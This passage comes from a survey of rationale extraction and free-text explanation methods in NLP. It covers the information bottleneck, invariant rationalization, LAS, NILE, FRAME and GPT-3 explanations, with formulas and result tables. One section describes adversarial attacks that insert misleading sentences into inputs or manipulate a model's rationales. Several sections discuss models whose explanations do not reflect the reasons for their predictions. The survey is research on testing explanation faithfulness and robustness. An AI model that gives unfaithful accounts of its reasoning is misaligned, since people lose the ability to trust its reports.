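Without sabotage, the gains were smaller. A2R raised agreement from 65.9 to 70.0 for smell and from 51.0 to 58.0 for palate, but left it almost unchanged for appearance (72.8 and 72.9). This fits the theory, because early in training for smell and palate, the 2016 design had chosen sentences about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews, but it did not show this pattern for appearance.

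### Setting the length in advance

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, replaced the hand-tuned length penalty of the 2016 model with a target. The information bottleneck is a general principle for compressing data: keep as little information as possible about the input $X$ while keeping what is needed to predict the label $Y$. If $Z$ is the compressed version and $I$ measures shared information, the aim is to minimise $I(X,Z) - \beta\, I(Z,Y)$. Here $Z$ is the set of sentences that the selector keeps. These quantities are hard to compute, so Paranjape and colleagues derived a substitute:

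$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\big[-\log q(y\mid m\odot x)\big] + \beta\sum_j \Big[p_j\log\frac{p_j}{\pi} + (1-p_j)\log\frac{1-p_j}{1-\pi}\Big]$$

The first part is the predictor's average loss on the sentences that the mask $m$ keeps. In the second part, $p_j$ is the selector's probability of keeping sentence $j$, and $\pi$ is now the target share of sentences to keep. The weight $\beta$ determines how much the second part matters.

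If the target is 0.2, a sentence with a probability of 0.2 adds nothing to the bracketed sum, one with 0.9 adds 1.15, and one with zero adds 0.22. The penalty therefore grows as a probability moves away from the target in either direction, whereas the 2016 penalty always falls when the model keeps less. A sentence gets a high probability only if keeping it improves the prediction enough to outweigh the penalty.

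The method kept close to its targets. For MultiRC, the target was 25% of the sentences and the model kept 26% on average, while a model with a conventional length penalty that stopped at the same target kept 11%. For BoolQ, the target was 20%, and the two models kept 22% and 4%, respectively.

In the next table, each cell after the first score column gives the label F1 score, then the token F1 score for agreement with human rationales. At test time, every selection model kept a fixed share of the sentences.

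| Dataset | Full text, labels only | Length penalty | Bottleneck | Human rationales for 25% of training texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 83.3 / 41.6 | 84.7 / 42.7 | 88.8 / 63.9 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 61.7 / 21.7 | 62.1 / 24.9 | 66.4 / 54.0 |
| Film reviews | 91.0 | 81.8 / 22.8 | 84.0 / 27.5 | 85.4 / 28.2 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 63.7 / 10.7 | 65.2 / 12.8 | 63.4 / 19.2 |
| Evidence Inference | 52.1 | 44.7 / 5.1 | 46.3 / 6.9 | 46.7 / 10.8 |

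The bottleneck improved both scores on every dataset, mostly by a few points. On FEVER and MultiRC, adding a modest number of human rationales helped much more and almost closed the gap with the full text. That version of the model replaces the bottleneck penalty with a penalty for giving low probabilities to sentences that people marked, so the larger gain came from the annotations. Scores on Evidence Inference were low because Paranjape and colleagues cut each article down to a single passage to fit it into BERT, and only 51.8% of these passages contained the evidence.

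A target length does not help prevent degeneration. The penalty depends only on the selection probabilities, so it is the same whether the model keeps a sentence as evidence or as a code for the label.

### Cues that predict the label but are not evidence

A selector can also choose words that predict the label but are not the reason for it. *Invariant Rationalization* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a beer review with a positive rating for smell. Because a beer's ratings are correlated, a model could also predict the smell rating from the description of the palate or the closing verdict. Select-then-predict models are normally trained to choose the short piece of text that best predicts the label, which is called the maximum mutual information criterion. This criterion does not favor the description of the smell if other passages predict the rating equally well.

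Their solution requires training examples from several "environments", such as different brands of beer. Suppose that a review's description of the smell matches the rating 90% of the time, and so does its closing verdict, which is a result of the rating. The description is favourable for half of one brand's beers and 60% of another's. When the description is favourable, the chance of a good rating is 90% for both brands. When the verdict is favourable, the chance is 90% for the first brand but 92.6% for the second, because the second brand has more good ratings overall. Knowing the brand therefore helps to predict the rating from the verdict but not from the smell.

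Chang and colleagues turned this difference into a training signal. Two predictors receive the same rationale, but only one also receives the environment. The selector minimises

$$L_i + \lambda\, h(L_i - L_e)$$

where $L_i$ is the loss of the predictor without the environment, $L_e$ is the loss of the one with it, and $h$ is a function that grows with the gap between them. A rationale that relies on the verdict leaves a gap, and the selector pays for it.

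They tested the method by adding commas and full stops to the beginnings of sentences in film reviews as a false cue. A comma went with a positive review 90% of the time in one training environment and 70% in the other, and the association was reversed in the test reviews. The 2016 design included the added punctuation in 78.24% of its test rationales and classified 72.25% of the reviews correctly. The invariant model never selected the punctuation and classified 87.05% of them correctly.

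The three-player model of 2019 would have failed here because its selector must leave no clues in the discarded text. The punctuation is a clue, so the selector's best strategy is to put all of it in the rationale. Requiring rationales to be comprehensive can therefore conflict with requiring them to be free of false cues.

For beer reviews, Chang and colleagues trained on those with the most closely correlated ratings, the reverse of what Lei and colleagues had done. They formed two environments by how closely the ratings were correlated. Compared with the 2016 design, agreement with the human annotations for 20-word rationales rose from 12.3 to 53.5 for appearance, from 34.3 to 42.6 for smell, and from 21.6 to 48.0 for palate. The three-player model did only slightly better than the 2016 design.

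The method does not filter out a false cue that works equally well in every environment. It also repairs the model more than its explanations. Chang and colleagues say that rationales with false cues may still faithfully reflect the model's behaviour.

The selector can create false cues that were not in the data. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, a 2025 paper by Wei Liu and colleagues, addresses this problem. Suppose "Pours" opens positive and negative reviews equally often, so the word carries no information. Early in training, a selector might by chance keep it in 60% of the negative reviews and 20% of the positive ones. If there are equal numbers of each, three quarters of the rationales with "Pours" now belong to negative reviews. The predictor learns to associate the word with negative reviews, which rewards the selector for keeping it in them. A code like the one in the 2019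 example could begin this way even with a flawless dataset. *Breaking Free from MMI*, another 2025 paper from the group, replaces the mutual information criterion with a score based on the size of the internal vectors that the network produces from a possible rationale.

### Sentences added to mislead the model

If a selector keeps only relevant text, irrelevant text should do no harm. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, tested this by inserting a misleading sentence into each test example, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a review that praises a beer's appearance. The correct label stays the same because the review is not about tea. They compared an ordinary BERT model with two selection models, the bottleneck model of Paranjape and colleagues and SPECTRA, which selects text without random draws. The table gives scores before and after the attack,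 averaged over insertions at the start and at the end.

| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | Bottleneck model | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews, appearance | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews, cleanliness | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

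Chen and colleagues emphasise that the selection models' scores fell less under attack on four of the five datasets. But on most of these, their scores were also lower to begin with. The selection models clearly succeeded only on the beer reviews. On SQuAD, ordinary BERT still scored highest of the three models after the attack, and on MultiRC all three finished within a point of each other.

The hotel reviews show why the protection can fail. When the inserted sentence was "My car is dirty" or "My car is clean", the bottleneck model's selector kept the adjective 98.5% of the time, compared with half of the time when the adjective was "old" or "new". The selector had apparently learned to pick out words about cleanliness regardless of what they described. For the beer reviews, it kept "horrible" or "fabulous" in a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time.

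On SQuAD, the bottleneck model's score also depended on where the misleading sentence appeared. It fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence was at the end of the passage and to 40.9 when it was at the start.

Training the selector on human rationales made it more vulnerable to misleading sentences. The drop in performance grew from 5.2 to 8.8 points on FEVER and from 20.6 to 30.0 on SQuAD. On MultiRC, the selector's agreement with people more than doubled, from 15.8 to 36.1, but it also kept the misleading sentence more often, up from 35.8% to 58.7% of the time. A high agreement score on ordinary texts would not have revealed this weakness. The selector had become better at finding text that resembles evidence, and the misleading sentences were written to resemble it.

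Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training text and penalised the selector for keeping them. This raised the bottleneck model's score under attack on FEVER from 82.6 to 87.0, even though the Wikipedia sentences were unrelated to the misleading sentences used in the attack.

These experiments mostly concern whether an attack changes the label. *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) reports that an attacker who adds words to the input can also change a model's rationale while its prediction stays the same. The added words led to degeneration or made models rely on false cues. Training on attacked film reviews and MultiRC passages to stabilise predictions did not make the rationales significantly more stable.

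### Searching without a selector

Another approach drops the selector and searches for a rationale after the model has made its prediction. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (Vafa, Blei and colleagues, 2021) did this for language models, which predict each word of a text from the words before it. Select-then-predict training is impractical for these models because every predicted word needs its own rationale. The network also shares its internal vectors between predictions, so words left out of one rationale could leak in through another.

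They define the best rationale for a word $y_t$ as the smallest set $S$ of earlier words that still makes $y_t$ the model's top prediction:

$$\min_S |S| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_{y'}\, p(y'\mid y_S) = y_t$$

A context of 100 earlier words has $2^{100}$ possible subsets, so the method builds the rationale greedily. It starts with no words and repeatedly adds the one that most increases the probability of $y_t$, until $y_t$ is the top prediction. Finding a four-word rationale this way takes 394 trial predictions. In one illustration, the model must predict "bark" and the rationale so far is "dogs". Adding "hungry" would give "bark" a probability of 0.13 and adding "loud" would give it 0.41, so the method adds "loud". For the word "constitutionality" in a sentence about a court rejecting a challenge to the death penalty, the method selected "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the",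 and left out "on Tuesday".

The search runs into the problem that Hase and colleagues described, because language models don't normally learn from texts with missing words. When GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, received only the word "the" from the middle of a text, its top prediction for the next word was another "the". Vafa and colleagues therefore trained it further on texts with randomly chosen words left out, which removed the error without worsening its predictions on complete texts. They report that their rationales matched human annotations better than rationales from attention and gradient methods did.

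This design has no selector that could pass on a code, and every rationale is sufficient by construction. But the greedy search may miss a smaller set, especially if two words are informative only in combination. It may also find a sufficient set that the model did not rely on. If "flat in the glass" and "without any foam" are each enough for a negative prediction, the search stops when it finds one, even if the model used the other when given the full review. The extra training also means that the rationales come from a slightly different model from the original, an objection Hsia and colleagues raised against a similar remedy.

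### Which agreement figures are comparable

Most of these papers support their methods with scores for agreement with people. Scores from different years are hard to compare because precision on the beer reviews depends heavily on experimental conditions, as these figures for the 2016 design on appearance show.

| Paper | Training reviews | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues (2016) | Ratings with weak correlations | 94.8% to 96.3% |
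| *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* | Standard beer task, whole sentences selected | 83.9% |
| Chang and colleagues, 20 words | Ratings with strong correlations | 13.5% |

HardKuma's precision for palate was similarly 89.8% in its own paper but 45.4% in the paper on interlocking. These differences are far larger than most of the new methods' improvements. For beer reviews, only figures from the same table are comparable.

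ERASER's shared annotations make comparisons only slightly easier. Paranjape and colleagues counted a selected passage as a match if its overlap with a marked one was above 0.1, while DeYoung and colleagues required 0.5, so their passage scores aren't directly comparable. Their token F1 scores use the same formula but depend heavily on the implementation. On MultiRC, DeYoung and colleagues' version of the 2016 model, trained on labels alone, scored zero. Paranjape and colleagues' version of the same idea, which used BERT and selected whole sentences, scored 19.9, and adding the bottleneck raised this only to 24.9.

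The token scores for ERASER's film reviews are probably the closest to a fair comparison across papers. A2R scored 34.9 and the bottleneck model 27.5, although the bottleneck model could select only whole sentences and the annotators had marked phrases. The 2016 design scored 24.1 in the A2R experiments but 32.2 in DeYoung and colleagues' version with BERT, so most of A2R's apparent lead over that design depends on which version is used.

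## 2020 to 2022: Testing written explanations against predictions

A select-then-predict model limits its predictor to the selected words, but a self-rationalizing model has no such limit. It can learn to choose labels and imitate human explanations without using the same information for both. Training penalises wrong labels and explanations that differ from human ones, but it doesn't penalise an explanation for giving a reason the model didn't use to choose the label.

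Comparing a model's explanations with human ones can even reward explanations that contradict the model's predictions. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* that when a model predicts B but the correct label is A, its explanation gets a higher BLEU score if it supports A, as the human explanation does. Researchers therefore looked for tests that involve the model's predictions.

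### Explanations that contradict each other

Contradictions between a model's explanations are an obvious warning sign. *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical system that answers questions about a photograph. Asked whether there is an animal, it answers yes, "because there is a dog in the image". Asked whether there is a husky, it answers no, because there is no dog in the image.

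They looked for such pairs in the 2018 explain-then-predict pipeline with attention. Their automated search had four steps:

1. Train another network to work backwards, from a premise and an explanation to a hypothesis. This network reproduced the original hypothesis exactly for 32.78% of the test pairs.
2. Take the pipeline's explanation for a test pair and produce statements that contradict it, either by deleting "not" or by moving its content into a template typical of another label. "Dog is a type of animal" becomes "not all dog are animal", for example.
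3. Give each contradictory statement and the original premise to the backwards network, which writes a new hypothesis.
4. Run the pipeline on the premise and the new hypothesis, and check whether its explanation exactly matches one of the contradictory statements.

The premise stays the same because two statements about "the man" conflict only if they describe the same scene. The annotators' wording was so uniform that only 2.6% of the test pairs had an explanation that neither contained "not" nor matched a known template.

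The search succeeded 1,044 times on 9,824 test pairs. Several hypotheses often led to the same contradiction, so there were 540 distinct pairs of inconsistent explanations. Camburu and colleagues checked 100 of these by hand and found that 82% of the new hypotheses were realistic. Most of the others repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training." This leaves about 443 realistic cases, a success rate of 4.51%. The true number of contradictions is probably higher, because step 4 misses those with slightly different wording.

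In one case, the premise described a man in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. For the hypothesis that he is outside in the snow, the pipeline predicted entailment and generated the explanation "snowboarding is done outside". For the simpler hypothesis that he is outside, it predicted contradiction and generated the explanation "snowboarding is not done outside".

Such contradictions were hard to find by hand. The search had turned up some about women and about snowboarding, so Camburu and colleagues read 20 of the test explanations that mentioned women and all 16 that mentioned snowboarding. They also read the first 50 test pairs, and found no contradictions in any of the three sets.

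A contradiction shows that an explanation misdescribes how the model reached its prediction, that the model reached a prediction in a faulty way, or both. The search doesn't show which. In the husky example, the system may have detected the dog while processing the first question and missed it while processing the second. Both explanations would then be faithful, and the error would be in the system's vision.

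In the snowboarding case, the false explanation did affect the label, because the pipeline's second network receives only the explanation. That does not explain why the first network generated it. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, which calls the procedure InconsistVerif, presents it as a step to take before asking which fault is responsible.

Passing the test would be weak evidence that a model's explanations reflect what its labels depend on. A model that wrote only true general statements, such as "snowboarding is done outside", would never contradict itself, even if its labels depended on something else.

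### Helping an observer without giving the answer away

Simulatability applies to every explanation, not just contradictory ones. It measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output, even when that output is wrong. The simplest version is the observer's accuracy when given the input and the explanation, minus its accuracy when given only the input.

An explanation that only states the label would score very well on this measure. Hase and colleagues wanted to correct for this leakage of the label without treating it as a fault, because good explanations usually reveal the answer. They estimated that human explanations do so about 85% of the time on CoS-E and 97% on e-SNLI.

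Their measure, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), sorts explanations into two groups. An explanation is leaking if the observer can predict the model's output from the explanation alone. LAS is the average of the two groups' gains, however many explanations each group contains:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac12(\text{LAS}_0+\text{LAS}_1), \qquad \text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group }k}\big(\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i,e_i]-\mathbb 1[\hat y_i\mid x_i]\big)$$

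Group 1 contains the leaking explanations, group 0 contains the others, and $n_k$ is the size of group $k$. The input is $x_i$, the explanation is $e_i$ and the model's output is $\hat y_i$. Each $\mathbb 1$ is 1 if the observer correctly predicts the output from whatever follows the bar, and 0 otherwise. An explanation contributes 1 if it changes a wrong prediction to a right one, −1 if it changes a right prediction to a wrong one, and 0 if it does neither. The human explanation for one CoS-E question, about when people buy more products, scored −1. The answer is "economic boom", but the explanation is "being able to use", another of the choices.

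Suppose that 900 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.88, while 100 others raise it from 0.70 to 0.75. The gains are 0.18 and 0.05. The ordinary average over all 1,000 explanations is

$$\frac{900\times0.18+100\times0.05}{1000}=0.167,$$

which is close to the gain of the leaking group alone. LAS is $(0.18+0.05)/2=0.115$. The explanations that don't give the answer away now count for half of the score, although they are only a tenth of the total.

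This equal weighting also makes LAS depend heavily on small groups. If 97% of e-SNLI explanations leak, only about 300 in the test set do not. Chance affects the grouping too, since an observer who guesses among three labels is right a third of the time. Hase and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with 2 to 100 groups, based on how strongly each explanation pointed to the output. The scores typically changed by less than a point.

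Their observer was a T5 network trained to predict the outputs of the model under study. During this training, they randomly hid either the input or the explanation. Without this step, the observer relied too much on explanations and did badly with the input alone, which would have made the explanations look more helpful than they were.

They used T5 to build four kinds of model, trained on a tenth of e-SNLI and on the three-choice version of CoS-E. The table gives LAS in percentage points and the observer's accuracy when given both the input and the explanation.

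| Source of the explanations | e-SNLI: observer's accuracy | e-SNLI: LAS | CoS-E: observer's accuracy | CoS-E: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36% | 4.31 | 90.11% | 14.73 |
| One network for both tasks, explains without the label | 93.72% | −15.83 | 81.05% | −7.07 |
| One network for both tasks, explains its predicted label | 99.97% | 4.34 | 92.31% | −1.31 |
| Explains first, then predicts (as in CAGE) | 93.87% | 0.55 | 82.21% | 3.76 |
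| Writes one explanation per answer, then chooses | 99.84% | 6.74 | 88.53% | 10.32 |

The adjustment matters most for the network that explains its predicted label, the design closest to WT5. On CoS-E, its explanations gave the observer the highest accuracy, but their LAS was slightly negative. BLEU scores do not show this problem. On e-SNLI, the four models' BLEU scores were all between 19.4 and 21.0 and had no correlation with LAS.

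Models that explained a particular label did better than comparable models that wrote explanations without one. When a single network wrote its explanation without the label, the explanations that did not leak tended to mislead the observer. This makes sense because such an explanation may support a label the network does not predict.

Hase and colleagues conclude that the last design explains roughly as well as people by this measure. The scores are not very stable, though. When they retrained everything from two other random starts, the −15.83 in the table became −5.55 and −4.66. The CoS-E score of the network that explains its predicted label ranged from −1.31 to 6.33. With RoBERTa as the observer, human explanations on e-SNLI scored −1.09 instead of 4.31. The design with one explanation per answer still scored higher than the other three models on both datasets from every random start.

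Three of the researchers also took the observer's role for 600 examples. The rank correlation between their results and T5's was 0.53 for leakage, but only 0.29 for the gain from each explanation. The researchers could guess the answer from 87 of the 214 explanations that T5 had classed as not leaking. The non-leaking group determines half of the score, so mistakes in it have a large effect.

Crowd workers then rated how well explanations supported the answer, from 1 to 5. Their ratings were only weakly related to LAS. The best predictor of a rating was whether T5 could predict the answer from the explanation alone. Raters may therefore favor explanations that leak the answer, which would be a problem for studies that rely on such ratings, including the one in which WT5's explanations were rated more convincing than human ones.

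Hase and colleagues also tried to train models to write better explanations. They rewarded a model when the observer could predict its output from the input and the explanation together, and penalised it when the observer could do so from the explanation alone. For the self-rationalizing model on CoS-E, leakage fell from 85.58% to 75.21% and LAS rose from −1.31 to 3.08. With the more stable of two training methods, LAS rose in three of four cases and fell in the other, but only one change was statistically significant.

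Even a perfect LAS would not show that a model's explanations are faithful. The imagined model described earlier predicts "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "sleeping" and explains that a man who is inspecting a uniform is awake. This explanation could raise the score by helping an observer who had expected a different label, even though the inspection had no influence on the prediction.

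### Whether the label and the explanation depend on the same things

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for a connection between the label and the explanation inside a network that produces both. They had first set aside pipelines that predict the label from the explanation alone, because even human explanations are often not enough to determine the label. The table shows how accurately T5 predicted labels from human explanations, with and without the input.

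| Dataset | Explanation only | Explanation and input | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67% | 98.72% | 1.05 |
| CoS-E, three choices | 84.84% | 90.42% | 5.58 |
| CoS-E, five choices | 68.63% | 80.84% | 12.21 |

With generated explanations, the pipeline was also less accurate than a self-rationalizing T5 (53.47% versus 64.84% on three-choice CoS-E). But nobody had checked whether a self-rationalizing model's explanations were related to the labels it predicted, so Wiegreffe and colleagues proposed two tests.

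T5 converts each piece of the input into a vector. The first test adds random noise to these vectors and increases the noise's variance step by step. If the label and the explanation depend on the same internal processing, they should become unreliable at about the same noise level. If the labels change while the explanations stay good, or the reverse, the two cannot be closely connected.

To score the quality of explanations for this test, Wiegreffe and colleagues took the accuracy of a network that predicts the label from the input and the explanation, and subtracted the accuracy of one that receives only the input. Unlike LAS, this score is based on the correct label, because under heavy noise the model often produced no valid prediction. A good explanation of a wrong prediction lowers the score, so a low score can result from bad predictions as well as bad explanations. Even without noise,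 T5's explanations scored −6.21 on three-choice CoS-E, compared with 21.26 for human ones.

On three-choice CoS-E, labels and explanations both stayed fairly stable up to a variance of 15 and broke down by 20. For the question about eating a hamburger with friends, the model still answered "have fun" at a variance of 10 and explained that "eating a hamburger with friends is fun". At 20 it no longer gave an answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". By 30 it was repeating "indigestion". The other two datasets gave similar results, and Wiegreffe and colleagues took this as evidence of a strong association between labels and explanations.

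The evidence is weaker than it looks, because noise that makes the input unreadable would disrupt any process that uses the input. Two separate T5 networks, one trained only on labels and the other only on explanations, might well break down at about the same noise variance, so passing this test is less informative than a clear failure would have been.

**Important words.** The second test compares which input words matter for each output. It uses gradients, which show how much a tiny change to a word's vector $x_i$ would alter the scores $l_k$ that the network gives to the words it writes. Because the network writes the label and the explanation as one text, the total importance of an input word splits into two parts:

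$$a(x_i)=\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{label}}\lVert\nabla_{x_i} l_k\rVert_1+\sum_{k\,\in\,\text{explanation}}\lVert\nabla_{x_i} l_k\rVert_1$$

The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Wiegreffe and colleagues hid the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that were most important for the label, trained a new model on the incomplete texts and measured the quality of its explanations. They then did the reverse, hiding the words most important for the explanation and measuring label accuracy. In both cases they compared the drop with the drop from hiding random words. Retraining avoids a common objection to removal scores, that the model was never trained on incomplete texts, but the retrained model is not the one that produced the original explanations.

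They first confirmed that the gradients identified useful words. Hiding the words most important for the label lowered label accuracy more than hiding random words did, and hiding the words most important for the explanation harmed explanations more than random hiding did. As they had hoped, the words important for one output also mattered for the other. On three-choice CoS-E, hiding the words important for the explanation lowered label accuracy more than random hiding did, though less than hiding the words important for the label. Hiding the words important for the label harmed explanations more than random hiding did on all three datasets.

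Comparing against random words is a weak test, because any sensible way of answering the hamburger question or writing an explanation will depend more on "hamburger" and "friends" than on "a" and "with". Two unrelated processes could therefore share many important words.

Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. An explanation that reflects how the network chose the label must depend on some of the same information as the label, so a model that fails either test has unfaithful explanations, but a model that passes both may have them too. In the "sleeping" example, "sleeping" is the most important word for both the label and the explanation, because the explanation replies to the claim that the man is asleep. Yet the explanation gives his inspection of the uniform as the reason for the label. A more direct test would be to add something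 to the input that changes the label and check whether the explanation mentions it, as later researchers did with hints in prompts.

### One explanation for every label

In *NILE*, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) tried to change the design so that they could directly test the explanation's influence on the prediction. They argue that in the explain-then-predict pipeline, the first network has already determined the label, and the form of its explanation reveals that label to the second network.

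NILE (Natural-language Inference over Label-specific Explanations) removes this clue by always producing all three forms. For each pair of sentences, three copies of GPT-2 write one explanation each. Each copy was trained only on human explanations of a single label. A RoBERTa network then scores the explanations, and NILE predicts the label whose explanation scores highest. The best design in the LAS experiments has the same basic structure.

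Kumar and Talukdar tried several ways of scoring explanations. One scores each explanation separately. In another, evidence against one label can count in favour of a different label. For example, if the network that generates explanations for entailment can only produce "A dog is a cat", this suggests contradiction.

Accuracy was low when RoBERTa received only the explanations, at 84.13% on the SNLI test set with separate scoring. Adding the premise and hypothesis raised accuracy to about 91% but created a new shortcut. RoBERTa could identify the label being scored from the form of the explanation, then judge from the premise and hypothesis whether that label was right, without using the explanation's content.

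To block this shortcut, they added training examples in which the right explanation must score higher than random explanations of the same form. For a pair labelled as entailment, the random explanations are entailment explanations from other pairs. They then tested RoBERTa by replacing the explanations with random ones of the same form.

| Version of NILE, separate scoring | Accuracy with its own explanations | Accuracy with random explanations | Accuracy with explanations only |
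|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra training examples | 91.6% | 88.1% | 69.4% |
| With the extra training examples | 91.3% | 35.3% | 46.1% |

Without the extra training, explanations from unrelated pairs worked almost as well as the right ones, so their content had hardly mattered. With the extra training, unrelated explanations reduced accuracy nearly to chance. The last column gives accuracy when RoBERTa receives the explanations without the two sentences, a test similar to ERASER's sufficiency score. By that test, the version without the extra training appears more faithful, even though the content of its explanations hardly affected its accuracy. Kumar and Talukdar conclude that general-purpose scores are not enough and that researchers need tests designed for the task.

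The fall to 35.3% shows that the predictions depend on the explanations, but not how. As the researchers acknowledge, they trained the model to reject the kind of explanation used in the test, and it may have learned other shortcuts. For example, a random explanation usually concerns different people and objects from those in the premise. RoBERTa might reject explanations on the wrong topic but, when all three explanations are on topic, still choose the label from the sentences alone. Explanations that stay on topic but contain a false claim would be a stricter test.

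Kumar and Talukdar also built a version whose explanations do not affect its predictions. It predicts the label from the two sentences, then displays whichever of the three explanations matches that label. Five people judged both systems' explanations for the first 100 test pairs and accepted, on average, 81.4 from this version and 82.4 from NILE. Readers evidently could not tell which system used its explanations, so a high acceptance rate is not evidence of faithfulness.

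NILE did improve on the earlier pipeline when both used the same newer networks. The rebuilt pipeline labelled 86.22% of the SNLI test pairs correctly, and people accepted 71.2 of its 100 explanations. The gap was larger on MultiNLI, which none of the systems had been trained on. There, people accepted about 46 of 100 explanations from NILE and 23 from the pipeline. But the version of NILE that ignores its explanations again did as well, with 48.

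### A check on the measures

Simulatability scores vary with the choice of observer, so Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, asked which observers give trustworthy results. The difficulty is that nobody knows the right score for an ordinary explanation. They therefore used a rationale that consists only of the model's predicted label. Nothing could be more consistent with the prediction, so its correct score is the maximum. They set three requirements:

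- The predicted label should score higher than any other rationale.
- The score should hardly change if other words with the same meaning replace the label, but should change a lot if the replacement has a different meaning.
- The score should not depend on how accurate the model is, because a label reveals the prediction equally well whether the prediction is right or wrong.

The observers in earlier work were pretrained on general text. Chan and colleagues compared them with an observer that had the same structure but started from random weights. The table shows the observer's gain in accuracy, in percentage points, when it receives the predicted label as the rationale. It also shows the difference in this gain between examples the model got right and those it got wrong. This difference should be zero.

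| Observer | e-SNLI: gain | e-SNLI: difference | CoS-E, three choices: gain | CoS-E, three choices: difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, learns correct labels (as in Wiegreffe and colleagues) | −1.70 | 20.18 | 17.93 | 27.56 |
| Pretrained, learns the model's outputs (similar to Hase and colleagues) | 9.10 | 32.97 | 18.60 | 23.20 |
| Not pretrained, learns the model's outputs | 54.77 | 1.85 | 23.83 | 5.37 |

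On e-SNLI, the first kind of observer gained nothing on average from being told the output it was supposed to predict. The second gained only 9 points, probably because a pretrained network can already predict most of the model's outputs from the input. The network's advantage is mainly on examples the model gets right. On examples the model gets wrong, the input misleads the observer and being told the output helps much more, which would explain the large differences.

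The observer without pretraining did best on the first and third requirements. It also did best on the second requirement on e-SNLI, but the observer that learns correct labels did better on both versions of CoS-E.

Chan and colleagues also tried to test people without the equivalent of pretraining. They asked five people to predict a model's answers to 50 CoS-E questions, first in ordinary English and then with every letter shifted by one place in the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp". With the shifted text, people had to learn from a few examples which patterns went with which answers. The predicted label raised their accuracy by 51.6 points in ordinary English and by 71.6 points in the shifted text.

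Much of the new observer's advantage comes from its weakness at the task. Its gain of 54.77 points on e-SNLI means that its accuracy from the input alone was at most 45.23%, not far above chance, so a rationale could help it a great deal. This weakness also makes the observer a poor substitute for the model, as Chan and colleagues concede. Using simulatability to measure faithfulness assumes that the observer reasons much as the model does, and an observer that can barely do the task probably doesn't. The model itself can't serve as the observer because it would predict its own outputs perfectly without any explanation.

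The ideal rationale in FRAME repeats the label, which is what LAS was designed to discount. The two are compatible in practice, since LAS could be calculated using an observer without pretraining. But a rationale that gets the highest possible score this way contains almost no information about how the model chose the label. Chan and colleagues also draw this conclusion, and recommend that future work look beyond the consistency of rationales with labels.

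## 2022 to 2026: From explanations learned from people to prompted ones

The models in these tests had learned to explain from large datasets of human explanations. WT5 had already shown that a big pretrained network needs only about 100 explanations if it also has all the labels. Larger language models need even fewer, because they can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt (the text a user gives the model) without further training.

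### Explanations from a few dozen examples

In *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts*, Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues (2021) limited models to 48 examples with labels and explanations. They trained T5-based models on all 48. They gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, no further training and put 28 to 45 of the examples in its prompt. The tasks were e-SNLI; ECQA, which has more detailed explanations for the kind of commonsense questions used in CoS-E; ComVE, where the model picks the sentence that violates common sense; and SBIC, where it judges whether a post is offensive.

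Crowd workers rated how well each explanation justified the answer, which gives a plausibility score from 0 to 100. They rated only explanations of correct predictions.

| Task | Label accuracy: largest T5-based model | Label accuracy: GPT-3 | Plausibility: largest T5-based model | Plausibility: GPT-3 | Plausibility: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 87.4% | 65.4% | 41.6 | 42.4 | 77.4 |
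| ECQA | 65.9% | 60.6% | 34.2 | 45.1 | 70.9 |
| ComVE | 89.0% | 74.0% | 33.4 | 42.2 | 77.2 |
| SBIC | 71.7% | 74.2% | 64.2 | 72.7 | 79.8 |

GPT-3's explanations were still much less plausible than human ones. Its SBIC score overstates their plausibility because the expected explanation for harmless posts was always "This post does not imply anything offensive." On offensive posts, GPT-3 scored only 52.6. GPT-3 was less accurate than the smaller model on three of the four tasks, but its explanations were more plausible on all four, so how well a model explains is a poor guide to how well it does the task.

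In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021), Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues compared GPT-3's explanations with those in existing datasets. For each of 250 test examples per dataset, three crowd workers chose the better explanation or called the two equal. GPT-3's prompt contained explanations from the dataset in one version of the comparison, and explanations that the researchers had carefully written (115 in total) in another.

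| Dataset | Dataset's explanations in the prompt: preferred GPT-3 / preferred crowd | Researchers' explanations in the prompt: preferred GPT-3 / preferred crowd |
|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% / 20.3% | 78.9% / 7.2% |
| ECQA | 34.4% / 52.7% | 45.7% / 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% / 63.6% | 40.7% / 49.6% |

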